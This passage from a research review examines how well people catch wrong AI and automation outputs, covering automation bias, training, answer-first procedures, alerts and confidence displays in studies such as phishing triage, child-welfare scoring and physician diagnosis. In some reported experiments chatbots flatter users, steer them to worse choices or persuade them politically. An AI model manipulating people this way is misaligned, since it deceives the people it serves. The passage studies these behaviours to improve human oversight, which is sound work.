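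A common lesson from this research is that people watch a system less carefully when it rarely fails, and the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) gives this warning about medical AI. In the 1992 report, however, performance depended on whether the automation's reliability changed. People whose automation steadily missed 7 of 16 malfunctions did no better than people whose automation steadily missed 2. If the groups were equal in size, each of these two had only six people, so the study could have missed a real difference. Both failure rates are also far higher than that of a system that fails once in a thousand cases.

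The second condition for missing failures was having other tasks to do. Parasuraman and colleagues found that when people only had to watch the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was steady or variable. Many researchers concluded that automation bias occurs only when people do several things at once.

*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies in which people could have checked the automation and done the task themselves. Some of the studies found automation bias even in people who had only one task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to verify. Checking a diagnosis takes more than a glance at a gauge, because people must gather facts and weigh them against each other. A difficult check may therefore use up attention in the same way as a second task.

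The evidence for this account is limited because few of the 40 studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control group. A later experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found that neither task complexity nor interruptions affected how often people missed errors or followed wrong alerts.

### Which verdicts security analysts question

Bad outputs can be easier to miss when they indicate no problem. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft product that sorts emails that staff report as possible phishing, meaning attempts to trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. In the trial, 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft each judged 25 emails under time pressure, and their pay depended partly on speed and accuracy.

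One group of 56 saw the AI agent's verdict on each email and could read its reasons. A control group of 52 received the emails in random order with no mention of AI. The remaining 59 received emails in the order set by the agent, with the likely attacks first, but did not know this.

The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 real emails in the trial, so Bono created some. To make a false "safe" verdict, he changed the verdict on a malicious email and replaced the explanation with one that fitted a harmless email of the same kind. He made sure nothing in the new explanation obviously conflicted with the email. Each analyst's queue contained one false "safe" verdict and one false "malicious" verdict.

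The table compares the analysts who saw the agent's verdicts with the control group, who did not. For the control group, agreement means reaching the same conclusion as the agent.

| Agreed with the agent when its verdict was | Saw the verdicts | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", and right | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", and wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Safe", and right | 86% | 65% |
| "Safe", and wrong | 46% | 17% |

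Only the differences for "safe" verdicts were statistically significant. Bono concludes that analysts did not simply approve the agent's warnings. They spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did. But a false "safe" verdict made them nearly three times as likely to miss an attack.

Most of this change came from their greater willingness to call an email safe. d′, calculated from the "safe" rows of the table, was about 1.3 in the control group and 1.2 among those who saw the verdicts, so both groups could tell attacks from harmless emails about equally well. The response criterion, c, was −0.3 in the control group and 0.5 among those who saw the verdicts, so people who saw the verdicts needed stronger signs before calling an email an attack.

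Whether the verdicts helped an office depended on how much worse it was to miss an attack there than to raise a false alarm. Each queue had 20 emails marked "safe", one of them wrongly. Among these 20, analysts who saw the verdicts would on average raise 2.7 false alarms and miss 0.46 attacks, compared with 6.7 false alarms and 0.17 missed attacks in the control group. The verdicts therefore reduced total harm if a missed attack was less than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. In the trial's scoring system, a missed attack counted as four times as bad.

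Bono recommends that analysts skip the emails the agent marks as safe, as the product already allows, because they tend to agree with those verdicts. Skipping them would save a lot of time and accounts for most of the productivity gain that Microsoft reports. But the analysts still caught 54% of the false "safe" verdicts. If nobody reads those emails, all of these errors will get through, and a rise in the agent's misses could go unnoticed until an attack succeeds.

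Because the errors were artificial, the trial could not test how often analysts catch the agent's real mistakes. Those might be easier to spot if their explanations fit the email badly, or harder if they occur on emails that also fool people. The trial also could not show whether analysts would notice a decline in the agent's accuracy, because each analyst saw only one error of each type and Bono had told those who saw the verdicts roughly how accurate the agent was.

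### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that call screeners at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, resisted many wrong outputs from a risk-scoring tool. The screeners decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect should be investigated. In August 2016 the county gave them the tool, which used welfare, criminal justice and health records to score each case from 1 to 20 on how likely the child was to be removed from home or reported again.

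The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some scores. Database queries wrongly returned zeros, which left parts of a family's history out of the calculation. Most of the scores shown were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with those screeners had seen and the decisions they had made up to December 2017. The error created a natural experiment that researchers could not ethically have set up, because they would have had to deliberately show wrong scores for real children.

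Besides the score, screeners knew what the caller had reported and could look up the family's records in the county's data system, which still held the correct information. The score came with no explanation and no list of the facts behind it.

Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners sent almost 60% for investigation when the true score was higher than the displayed one, and about 30% when the displayed score was correct or too high. If they had relied only on the displayed score, the two rates would have been the same.

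The investigators' findings support the screeners' choices. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the others.

Screeners responded less consistently to scores that were too high. The drop in investigations of these cases was clear only in the highest range. Cases with a predicted risk of removal of 18 or more carried a "mandatory" label, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close them without an investigation. Screeners investigated 66% of all cases with this label and 57% of those that should not have had it, so they distinguished wrong labels from right ones only moderately well.

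The faulty zeros may help explain this difference. If a family's score was too low, a screener who opened the records could find an incident the score had left out. Spotting a score that was too high meant realising that the records contained too little to justify it. Screeners may also have worried more about leaving a child in danger than about making an unnecessary visit.

It is possible that screeners paid little attention to the scores, in which case the errors would hardly have mattered. But their decisions did change when the tool arrived. The share of all cases investigated stayed at about 45%, while the share of the highest-risk cases investigated rose from 58% to 71%. (These are the cases that should have had the mandatory label, whether or not they did.)

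After the tool arrived, screeners investigated these highest-risk cases about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. The score alone therefore can't easily explain the rise to 71%. The tool may also have prompted screeners to look at records more carefully, although the study did not test this.

The study shows that staff do not always defer to a computer, but not that screeners noticed the fault. They could have judged each family on the evidence without suspecting that the tool was broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying the facts behind each score might have helped screeners detect the fault, or might instead have led them to trust that summary and stop opening the records.

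The screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed. Staff who have always worked with a score may be less practised at reading the records, and De-Arteaga and colleagues could not tell whether such staff would do as well.

### What people need to detect a decline

The screeners' clearest advantage over the chatbot users was independent information. They could consult the call and the records, while the chatbot users had only their own knowledge and did best where that knowledge was good. But access to evidence is not enough, since the phishing analysts could inspect every suspicious email in detail and still accepted nearly half of the false "safe" verdicts.

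People also need time to use the information without other work competing for their attention. De-Arteaga and colleagues list having time to inspect the records as one likely reason for their result, and people in the gauge experiments detected failures well when they had no other task. Neither study varied the time limit, so neither shows how much time is enough.

Authority to disagree matters once someone doubts an output. The hotline screeners could overrule even a mandatory label with a supervisor's approval, and about a third of the labelled cases ended without an investigation. Authority would not have been enough for the chatbot user who doubted the firewall instructions but did not know how else to do the task. No study here compared staff with and without such authority, so its separate effect is unknown.

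People also need feedback to notice degraded outputs. In the gauge experiment, an undetected malfunction corrected itself after ten seconds, so the people who missed the most failures had the least reason to think anything was wrong. Likewise, the chatbot users who chose a weak password faced no consequences.

Even with perfect feedback, one person may see too few cases to recognise a decline. Suppose a system's error rate triples from 5% to 15%, and a reviewer fully checks 20 outputs and finds every error among them. If she raises the alarm at three or more errors, she will detect the decline 60% of the time and raise a false alarm 8% of the time when nothing has changed. With 100 checked outputs and a threshold of ten errors, those rates become about 94% and 3%. The welfare official in the earlier example had time for 40 full checks in a shift, so she would need two and a half shifts to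 reach 100, while five officials who pooled their results would need half a shift.

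## What awareness training changes

Awareness training aims to make people catch more of an AI system's mistakes. The name covers at least four different things:

- A warning tells users that the system can be wrong.
- Teaching explains how the system works and where it is likely to fail.
- Practice with examples shows users wrong outputs, ideally next to right ones.
- Practice with feedback makes users judge outputs and then tells them whether they judged correctly.

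A warning does not identify which outputs are wrong, so by itself it should change only the response criterion (c), a person's general readiness to reject outputs, as it did for the warned analyst in the earlier example.

Teaching can raise sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, if it connects the system's weaknesses to something the user can see. An analyst who knows that the software learned from summer images can be more careful with its labels on snowy images. Knowing only that neural networks learn from data would not help her decide which labels to doubt. Practice with examples should raise sensitivity to similar errors. Feedback should help most, because it also shows people how often the system is wrong and how often their own doubts are justified.

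Warnings could still raise sensitivity indirectly, because a warned person may check more outputs, and each check produces evidence about whether the output is right. But checking takes time. An analyst with four minutes can respond to a warning by watching the raw video, while one with thirty seconds can only reject more labels without checking them.

### Two courses that catch the same errors

Suppose an office receives 1,000 AI outputs, of which 50 are wrong. Before training, staff reject 40% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones. The office then tries two courses on two similar teams.

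| | Before training | After course A | After course B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected, of 50 | 20 (40%) | 30 (60%) | 30 (60%) |
| Right outputs rejected, of 950 | 95 (10%) | about 238 (25%) | 95 (10%) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.03 | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Response criterion (c) | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Share of rejected outputs that were wrong | 17% | 11% | 24% |

Staff catch ten more errors after either course, but after course A they also discard about 140 more correct outputs, or about 14 for each additional error caught. Course A is therefore an improvement only if accepting a wrong output is more than about 14 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. Staff who took it are slightly worse than before at telling correct outputs from wrong ones.

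The criterion (c) also falls after course B, although staff reject no more correct outputs than before. It falls because c is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the average correct output and the average wrong one, and that midpoint moves when sensitivity (d′) rises. A lower c is therefore a sign of indiscriminate suspicion only if d′ has stayed the same or fallen.

Rejected outputs also create work. If staff need 12 minutes to redo each one by hand, they spend 23 hours on this before training, 25 hours after course B and more than 53 hours after course A. An office already short of time would have to take the 30 additional hours after course A from other work, possibly from checking.

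A trainer who tested staff only on wrong AI outputs would give both courses the same score. Several of the best-known training experiments have this weakness.

### What a warning can do

Warnings are easy to give, and most of the experiments on automation include one. The students in Skitka's cockpit experiment heard a warning and still followed most of the aid's wrong directives. The warning may have helped a little, but the experiment had no unwarned group with the same aid for comparison. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, in experts or in beginners. Training and instructions may still reduce the bias, even if they cannot prevent it.

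A short warning reduced the influence of chatbots in two experiments on political persuasion, reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed. In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 Americans discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The researchers had instructed both chatbots to change people's minds. Some participants first read a few sentences explaining that chatbots make unintentional mistakes, can be prompted to persuade, and may present only one side of an issue.

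In the pooled data from the two experiments, the warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The second experiment also tested a longer warning that revealed which way the chatbot would argue, but it worked no better than the general one.

These results don't show that the warning made people more discerning. The chatbot was trying to persuade everyone, so the experiments couldn't test whether the warning also led people to wrongly resist an honest adviser. They measured only the top row of the table. People's general trust in generative AI did not fall significantly, which Orchinik and Rand take as a sign that the warning had a specific effect. But measuring trust doesn't show how much people rely on AI, and Orchinik and Rand call for research on whether warned people keep the benefits of accurate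 AI.

Warnings about persuasion may also work because people resist influence once they recognise that someone is trying to influence them, which is the theory the experiments drew on. This doesn't apply to ordinary errors. When software mistakes a grain truck for a rocket launcher, no one is trying to influence the analyst, so a warning would not trigger that resistance.

### Practice with failures

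Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology compared warnings with direct experience of failure in experiments on a simulated spacecraft. Participants supervised its life-support system with an automated aid, which raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. They could check a diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. They also had to record a reading every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared, so checking competed with other work.

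In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that people who had experienced a diagnostic aid's failures during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report that 21% of participants in that experiment followed a wrong diagnosis when the aid later produced one. Most of these participants had not checked it properly. The experiment had 24 participants, so 21% is five people, and it is better evidence that exposure to failures increases checking than that it prevents errors.

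The benefit was narrow. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey repeated the exercise with 23 engineering students and a different kind of failure. All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. About half trained with an aid that missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter gave them feedback on how well they had detected faults. The others trained with an aid that worked perfectly.

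Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly before it missed one.

| | Warning only | Warning and missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of information looked up per minute when no alarm was on | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

Students who had only heard a warning were therefore far more likely to miss the first fault, but almost caught up by the second. Their first experience of a missed fault seems to have taught them what the warning had not. (With so few students, each percentage represents only a handful of people.)

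Near the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, which neither group had seen it do before. About three-quarters of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Training on missed faults had made one group watch for them, but that group checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the other did. The reverse also seems to hold. According to Bahner and colleagues, a 2006 paper by the Berlin group found that encountering wrong diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses more, but did not make them watch more closely while the aid was silent.

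Functional specificity, as the researchers call it, is partly desirable, because people shouldn't distrust a function that works well just because another works badly. But it makes training harder to design. A welfare office whose software flags suspicious claims and summarises files would need to show staff examples of suspicious claims it missed, claims it wrongly flagged and summaries it got wrong. Staff would still be unprepared for a kind of failure that nobody had anticipated.

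In a larger experiment, students who had seen the aid fail made fewer errors as well as checking more. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), tested 88 engineering students, again after warning all of them to cross-check every diagnosis. For half the students, the first diagnosis of the session was wrong. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed the later wrong diagnosis (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had (5%), a statistically significant difference. Whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times made no significant difference.

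Some students looked at the right evidence without taking it in. Eleven followed the final wrong diagnosis, and five of them had opened every display needed to see that it was wrong. When the researchers asked these five what the displays had shown, four could not answer correctly. Three of them remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much lower. A rule that staff must open the evidence before they approve an output would not have stopped these errors, and a computer log would have recorded the checks as complete.

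The published results of the Berlin experiments don't include how often people rejected correct diagnoses, so d′ cannot be calculated. The students who had seen the aid fail probably became better at telling correct diagnoses from wrong ones, because they looked at more of the displays, which contained enough information to show whether a diagnosis was correct. But a student who had decided to reject the aid's next diagnosis regardless would have scored just as well.

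The students also learned of each mistake quickly, because the alarm stayed red if they approved a wrong repair. Their training therefore combined examples of failure with feedback, and the feedback may have been what mattered. Feedback and a small bonus also raised d′ in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, but participants were still receiving both when the researchers measured the improvement, so it is unclear how much would remain after the feedback stopped.

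### Intelligence analysts and fake images

Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) measured sensitivity and the criterion separately in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, a study of 32 analysts who worked for the US government in 2024. Each analyst judged whether 40 images were real photographs or AI-generated, attended a 30-minute training session, and then judged another 40. Together they made 2,544 judgments.

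An expert led the session remotely, using slides with 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones. The expert pointed out impossible hands, waxy skin, objects that could not work, inconsistent shadows and scenes that made no cultural or historical sense. The real photographs had blemishes from compression and poor focus, to teach analysts that a blemish doesn't prove an image is fake.

Sensitivity rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003). The criterion moved slightly towards calling images fake, but the shift was not statistically significant. The training therefore resembled course B more than course A.

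The paper's main figure, a 9-percentage-point rise in accuracy, appears too high. Half the analysts saw one set of images before the training and another set after it, and the other half saw the sets in the opposite order. According to the published regression results, accuracy rose from 72% to 73% in one group and from 68% to 78% in the other. The 9 points are the difference between these rises. But both groups received the training, so this difference mostly reflects one set of images being harder. The average of the two rises, about 5.5 points, is a better estimate of the improvement.

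The same correction changes which images improved most. Kamali and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to real photographs, on which they report a 14-point rise. Averaging the two halves, which is accurate to about a point, gives a different result.

| Correct judgments | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated images | 78% | 86% |
| Real photographs | 64% | 67% |

These averages imply almost the same change in d′ as the paper reports, which suggests that the averages are right and that the conclusion about sensitivity holds. Some of the gain could still come from practice, because every analyst took the course and no comparison group judged 80 images without it.

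Training people to spot fake images can make them worse at recognising real ones. Kamali and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Chen and others in which training improved accuracy on fake faces by nearly 20 points but reduced it on real faces by 5. They also cite an experiment in which a written checklist of visual clues, without pictures or feedback, produced no significant improvement. Showing people many examples seems to work better than giving them rules, although no study compared the Kamali course directly with a checklist.

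The study shows that half an hour of teaching with examples can improve professional judgement. Spotting wrong advice is a different task in several ways, so the same method may not help analysts do it.

People can often spot a fake image by examining it, but to find out that advice is wrong, they usually have to look beyond the advice. In the 14:06 example, the drone images are genuine and only the label is wrong. The analyst could study the pixels for signs of AI generation and correctly find none. To discover the mistake, she has to watch the video or call the unit that passed the farm. A fake image may also support a true claim, and a well-written AI report may be entirely wrong without any obvious flaw.

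The analysts also received no advice on what to conclude. They judged each image themselves, so they were not under pressure to agree with a system that had usually been right. Training could make people better at spotting errors without making them more willing to overrule a recommendation.

Half the images were fake, while most decision-support systems are wrong much less often. If 50 of 1,000 images were fake and the trained analysts' error rates stayed the same, they would catch 43 fakes and reject about 310 real photographs. If fakes were that rare, the analysts would probably become less suspicious and reject fewer real photographs, but they would miss more fakes.

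### Trained physicians with a faulty chatbot

The closest test of whether trained professionals still follow wrong AI advice comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what chatbots can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical sources. About 70% of them consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician.

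For half the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

| | Unaltered recommendations | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After adjustment, the differences were 14 points for reasoning and 18 points for the leading diagnosis, both statistically significant. These averages probably understate the effect in the three cases with wrong recommendations. If the averages cover all six cases and the errors had no effect on the other three, the share of correct leading diagnoses fell by about 29 points in the cases with wrong recommendations.

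A 20-hour course, far longer than most staff could expect, did not make physicians immune to wrong advice. But the trial can't show that the course was useless, because it had no untrained group, which might have done much worse. It also had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may come from physicians who didn't get a correct recommendation and made the mistake they would have made alone.

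In a later trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave a similar group of 72 AI-trained physicians six cases, again with errors in three of the recommendations (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*). Half of the physicians also saw ratings of how likely each recommendation was to be accurate, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Training had evidently left room for improvement, but whether more training would have achieved as much as the ratings is unknown.

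General lessons about AI may be the wrong training. Horowitz and Kahn's survey suggests that people with a little AI background can show more automation bias, and the West Point comparison could not show that education protected the cadets. The laptop users who rejected bad advice about screen locks did so because of what they knew about screen locks rather than chatbots. A welfare official might likewise gain more from a day of training on housing benefit rules, or on the errors in last year's fraud scores, than on how language models work. None of the experiments discussed here compared these two kinds of training.

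### How long the effect lasts

The longest measured effect of seeing an aid fail lasted about two hours. In a study by Reichenbach and colleagues, among students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen the aid fail at the start then opened 97% of the displays they needed, compared with 92% for the others. The gap did not shrink significantly during the session.

Trust, by contrast, fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. This is roughly what the delta rule predicts for people's estimates of a system's reliability. If checking had depended only on those estimates, it should have declined as trust returned. The students may instead have formed a habit of checking, which would be useful for training because habits can outlast the memory of what caused them.

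But a two-hour laboratory study is a weak basis for predicting behaviour in an office. A habit that lasts through 20 correct outputs may not last through 2,000. The students were also still learning to use the aid when it failed, so the failure may have shaped their routine from the start. Staff who have accepted a system's outputs for a year already have a routine, and one training day would have to change it.

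None of the training experiments described above retested participants weeks or months later. Kamali and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure retention and say that a test after days or weeks would show how quickly the gains fade. The physicians had finished their course before the trial began, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much of the course's benefit remained.

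Training can also become outdated even if people remember it. Analysts who learned in 2024 to look for malformed hands will gain little from it once image generators draw hands correctly. It may even make their judgments worse if they take a normal hand as proof that an image is real. The same could happen to an official who learned the typical errors of a fraud-scoring system before its supplier replaced the underlying model.

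### Training under a deadline

A limited search found no experiment on awareness training that compared trained and untrained people both with and without time pressure. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because organisations often rely on training to protect decisions that staff make in a hurry. Swaroop and colleagues, for example, varied the time limits and how the AI gave its advice, but not participants' training.

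The training studies included conditions close to time pressure but did not test its effects. Kamali and colleagues allowed 30 minutes for each set of 40 images, but analysts averaged 27 seconds per image and most finished early. The physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, whether or not the chatbot was wrong. In the spacecraft simulation, a clock showed how long each fault had lasted, but participants had no deadline for their decisions.

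In the spacecraft experiment, students who had seen an early failure checked more displays than the others but did not take significantly longer over each diagnosis. If training makes checks more thorough without slowing them down, much of its benefit could remain under time pressure.

In the earlier example, which used the search model from *Counting the Bandages*, a full 12-minute check found 80% of errors and a 2.4-minute check found 27%. A course that persuaded staff to make full checks instead of brief ones would almost triple the share of errors they find when they have 12 minutes, but would change nothing when they have only 2.4. If a course instead taught staff where errors usually are, cutting the average time to find one from 7.5 minutes to 5, they would find 38% of errors even in 2.4 minutes.

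A course that makes people willing to check AI outputs could do harm under a deadline. People who feel they ought to check but have no time may reject the output instead, which is how people who took course A came to reject 140 correct outputs. Such rejections leave a fraud office with more files to review by hand, and could lead a headquarters under attack to ignore a correct warning.

An experiment to settle whether a deadline reduces the benefit of training would need four groups, trained and untrained, each with a short and a long time limit. It would need enough correct outputs to show whether trained people were rejecting those too, and would ideally test the same people again some months later. It would also have to be large, because detecting a 10-point reduction in the benefit, for example, takes about four times as many people as detecting an average benefit of 10 points. The analyst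 study, with 32 participants, could estimate even the average benefit only roughly.

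## Procedures and interfaces that make people check

Training works only if people remember and apply it when a deadline is close. An organisation can instead change the steps of the task, for example by hiding the AI's answer until the user has recorded their own. Such measures, which medical researchers call cognitive forcing functions, interrupt a quick judgement at the moment of decision and make the person think. Hospital examples include checklists, a pause before a diagnosis, and a rule that the doctor must explicitly rule out an alternative.

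### Holding back the AI's answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied this idea to AI advice. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each, then replace it with a low-carbohydrate ingredient of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but on a quarter of the questions it had failed to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate.

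In the ordinary designs, the suggestion appeared at once. Three forcing designs held it back:

- Participants gave their own answer, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds.
- Participants waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, while a message told them that the AI was processing the image.
- Participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
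|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong suggestion | | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the suggestion was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance but left overall accuracy almost unchanged, probably because it also reduced the use of correct advice. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, so the averages in the table imply that accuracy with a correct suggestion fell from about 72% to 67%. Per 100 questions, forcing would then have produced about five more correct answers where the AI was wrong and about four fewer where it was right. Forcing would be more useful in jobs where following a wrong output does much more damage than rejecting a right one.

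The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. Participants found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones, and tended to give the lowest ratings to the designs that protected them best. An office that introduces such a procedure should therefore expect some staff to look for ways around it.

Participants had no deadline, and a fixed wait takes up a lot of time when there is a queue. Waiting thirty seconds for each of 200 fraud scores would take 100 minutes of an eight-hour shift. An official could use that time to read the file, but only if it is already open.

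The alien-medicine puzzles of Swaroop and colleagues show more clearly how much time answering first adds. In their first experiment, people working under timers took 39 seconds per puzzle when the AI's recommendation came with it and 56 seconds when they had to answer first. At those speeds, a person would finish about 31 puzzles in 20 minutes with the recommendation shown from the start, or 21 when answering first. People gave the same answer as the AI on 56% of its wrong or inferior recommendations when they saw the recommendation from the start, and on 42% when they answered first. In the second experiment, people under timers were also faster and more overreliant when the recommendation came with the puzzle, and both differences were statistically significant.

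Swaroop and colleagues did not report separately how often people rejected the best recommendations. Citing a study by Fogliato and others, they warn that experts who have already worked out an answer may pay less attention to the AI's. That study found no difference in time between seeing the AI's answer first and working out one's own first, so the extra 17 seconds may not apply to every task.

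Forcing procedures do not always work, even without a deadline. In an experiment on psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, cited in a 2026 paper on alerts, three such procedures failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations. Judging violence risk is closer to an official's work than choosing ingredients is.

To answer before seeing the software's answer, a person also needs evidence to judge from. The analyst at 14:06 could name the vehicles herself if the software first showed her the drone images without a label. But if it had searched thousands of images and shown her these three trucks only because it had labelled them, she would already know that it had found something.

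### Alerts and compulsory replies

An interface can show the AI's advice as usual and interrupt the user only when something looks wrong. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 150 people who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and prepare a work presentation. The researchers had the chatbot try to steer the user at ten points in the two conversations, for example by flattering them or describing one hotel much more warmly than another. A separate AI model monitored the conversation for such manipulation.

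When the system detected manipulation, an animated dog beside the chat barked and asked the participant to reconsider. One group could dismiss the alert and carry on. Another had to type a reply, with any text accepted, before the conversation could continue. Two other groups got no alerts but read a briefing about manipulation beforehand, and one of these also wrote an example of a manipulative message.

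| Protection | Followed the chatbot's steer |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Alert that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Alert that required a written reply | 63.0% |
| Briefing | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% |

Only the alert that people could dismiss made a statistically significant difference compared with no protection. The difference was clearest for a hotel with lower ratings and a higher price than its neighbour. Half of the unprotected group chose it, compared with 13% of those who could dismiss the alerts.

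The result does not show that a compulsory reply makes alerts less effective. The groups had 30 people each, and the difference between the two kinds of alert was not significant. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages, runs from no effect of the reply to a 19-percentage-point increase in compliance. But the result also does not support the assumption that demanding more of people protects them better, and the replies take time. The detection model's error counts imply about 13 alerts per person, nearly a third of them at points where the researchers had planned no manipulation.

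The study had no deadline. It also does not show whether the alerts made people reject good suggestions, because the compliance rate covers only the steered choices. Some steers were matters of taste, so following them was not always a mistake.

An alert is useful because it appears only at certain moments. In a second cockpit experiment, Skitka had 144 students fly alone or in pairs, and showed half of the crews the word "Verify" with every directive from the automated aid. This constant prompt had no significant effect on errors. Telling students that they must verify every directive didn't significantly help either, but explaining the two kinds of automation error reduced the number of wrong directives followed from an average of 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. The gauges gave students only seconds to respond, but the experiment did not vary that time.

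Many organisations ask for a written reason only when staff reject an output. If accepting takes one click and rejecting takes a two-minute note, an official who is unsure and behind schedule has an incentive to accept. Requiring a reason for both choices removes that incentive. It also produces a record that a supervisor can inspect. A reason such as "matches the landlord's letter of 3 May" is harder to give without checking the output than a click is.

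None of the experiments discussed here compared one-sided reasons with two-sided ones, with or without a deadline. The compulsory replies in *AI Watchdog* are the closest test, and they suggest that people can write a reply without thinking about it. Giving reasons for 200 outputs, at 30 seconds each, would again take 100 minutes. An office could ask for reasons on a random tenth of outputs, which would take only 10 minutes but would not affect most hurried acceptances.

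### Showing sources, age and confidence

The analyst needs two or three seconds to read a line such as "image taken yesterday, 15:40". If the trucks could have moved since then, she has a specific reason to doubt this label but not the next one, which may rest on images from ten minutes ago. In principle, showing the age of the data can improve her ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones (d′) without making her suspicious of every output. This prediction still needs to be tested under a deadline, and the timestamp helps only with errors caused by old data.

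Showing the source helps if it makes the answer quicker to check. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. A link that opens the exact page of a benefit claim meets that condition better than a list of 14 documents. Labels alone may have little effect: in a shopping experiment they also cite, fewer than a quarter of people noticed that a chatbot was steering them towards a sponsored product, and an explicit "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence.

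A source also differs from an AI system's account of its own reasoning. The landlord's letter exists independently of the software, so the official can compare the software's output with it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its answer.

Confidence displays are the quickest to read. Software might mark one label as 95% certain and another as 60%, and an analyst with time for one check would choose the second. This works only if the figures are calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the labels marked 95% are correct. Otherwise she may check the wrong label.

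In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, one of the two ordinary designs showed participants the AI's confidence in its suggestion whenever that confidence was low. Performance with this display did not differ significantly from performance with the explanation alone, either overall or on the questions where the AI was wrong. In the later trial by Qazi and colleagues, ratings of likely accuracy did raise the scores of AI-trained physicians, so the display's form or the reader's expertise may matter. Neither result shows how people use a confidence figure when they have only seconds to decide.

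### How much an alert should tell people

In a fast task, a longer alert leaves less time for the next one. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) had 114 people monitor four simulated drones in scenes lasting about 17 seconds. The screen showed 24 changing numbers, such as battery levels and wind speeds, and participants had to click on any that became critical. Before each scene, a briefing told them about either most or few of the problems to come.

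A voice assistant helped the participants. For one group, it announced each problem in full and in order ("drone 3, battery low") until it ran out of speaking time, and then only beeped. For the other group, it took account of what the briefing had led listeners to expect. If a listener already expected trouble with drone 3, it said only "battery low" and used the time saved to announce something else.

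| | Full alerts | Alerts adapted to the listener |
|---|---|---|
| Problems detected | 78.5% | 85.8% |
| Problems detected after a briefing on few of them | 74.5% | 86.0% |
| Problems detected after a briefing on most of them | 82.4% | 85.7% |
| Alerts given for problems missing from the briefing | 38.3% | 94.1% |

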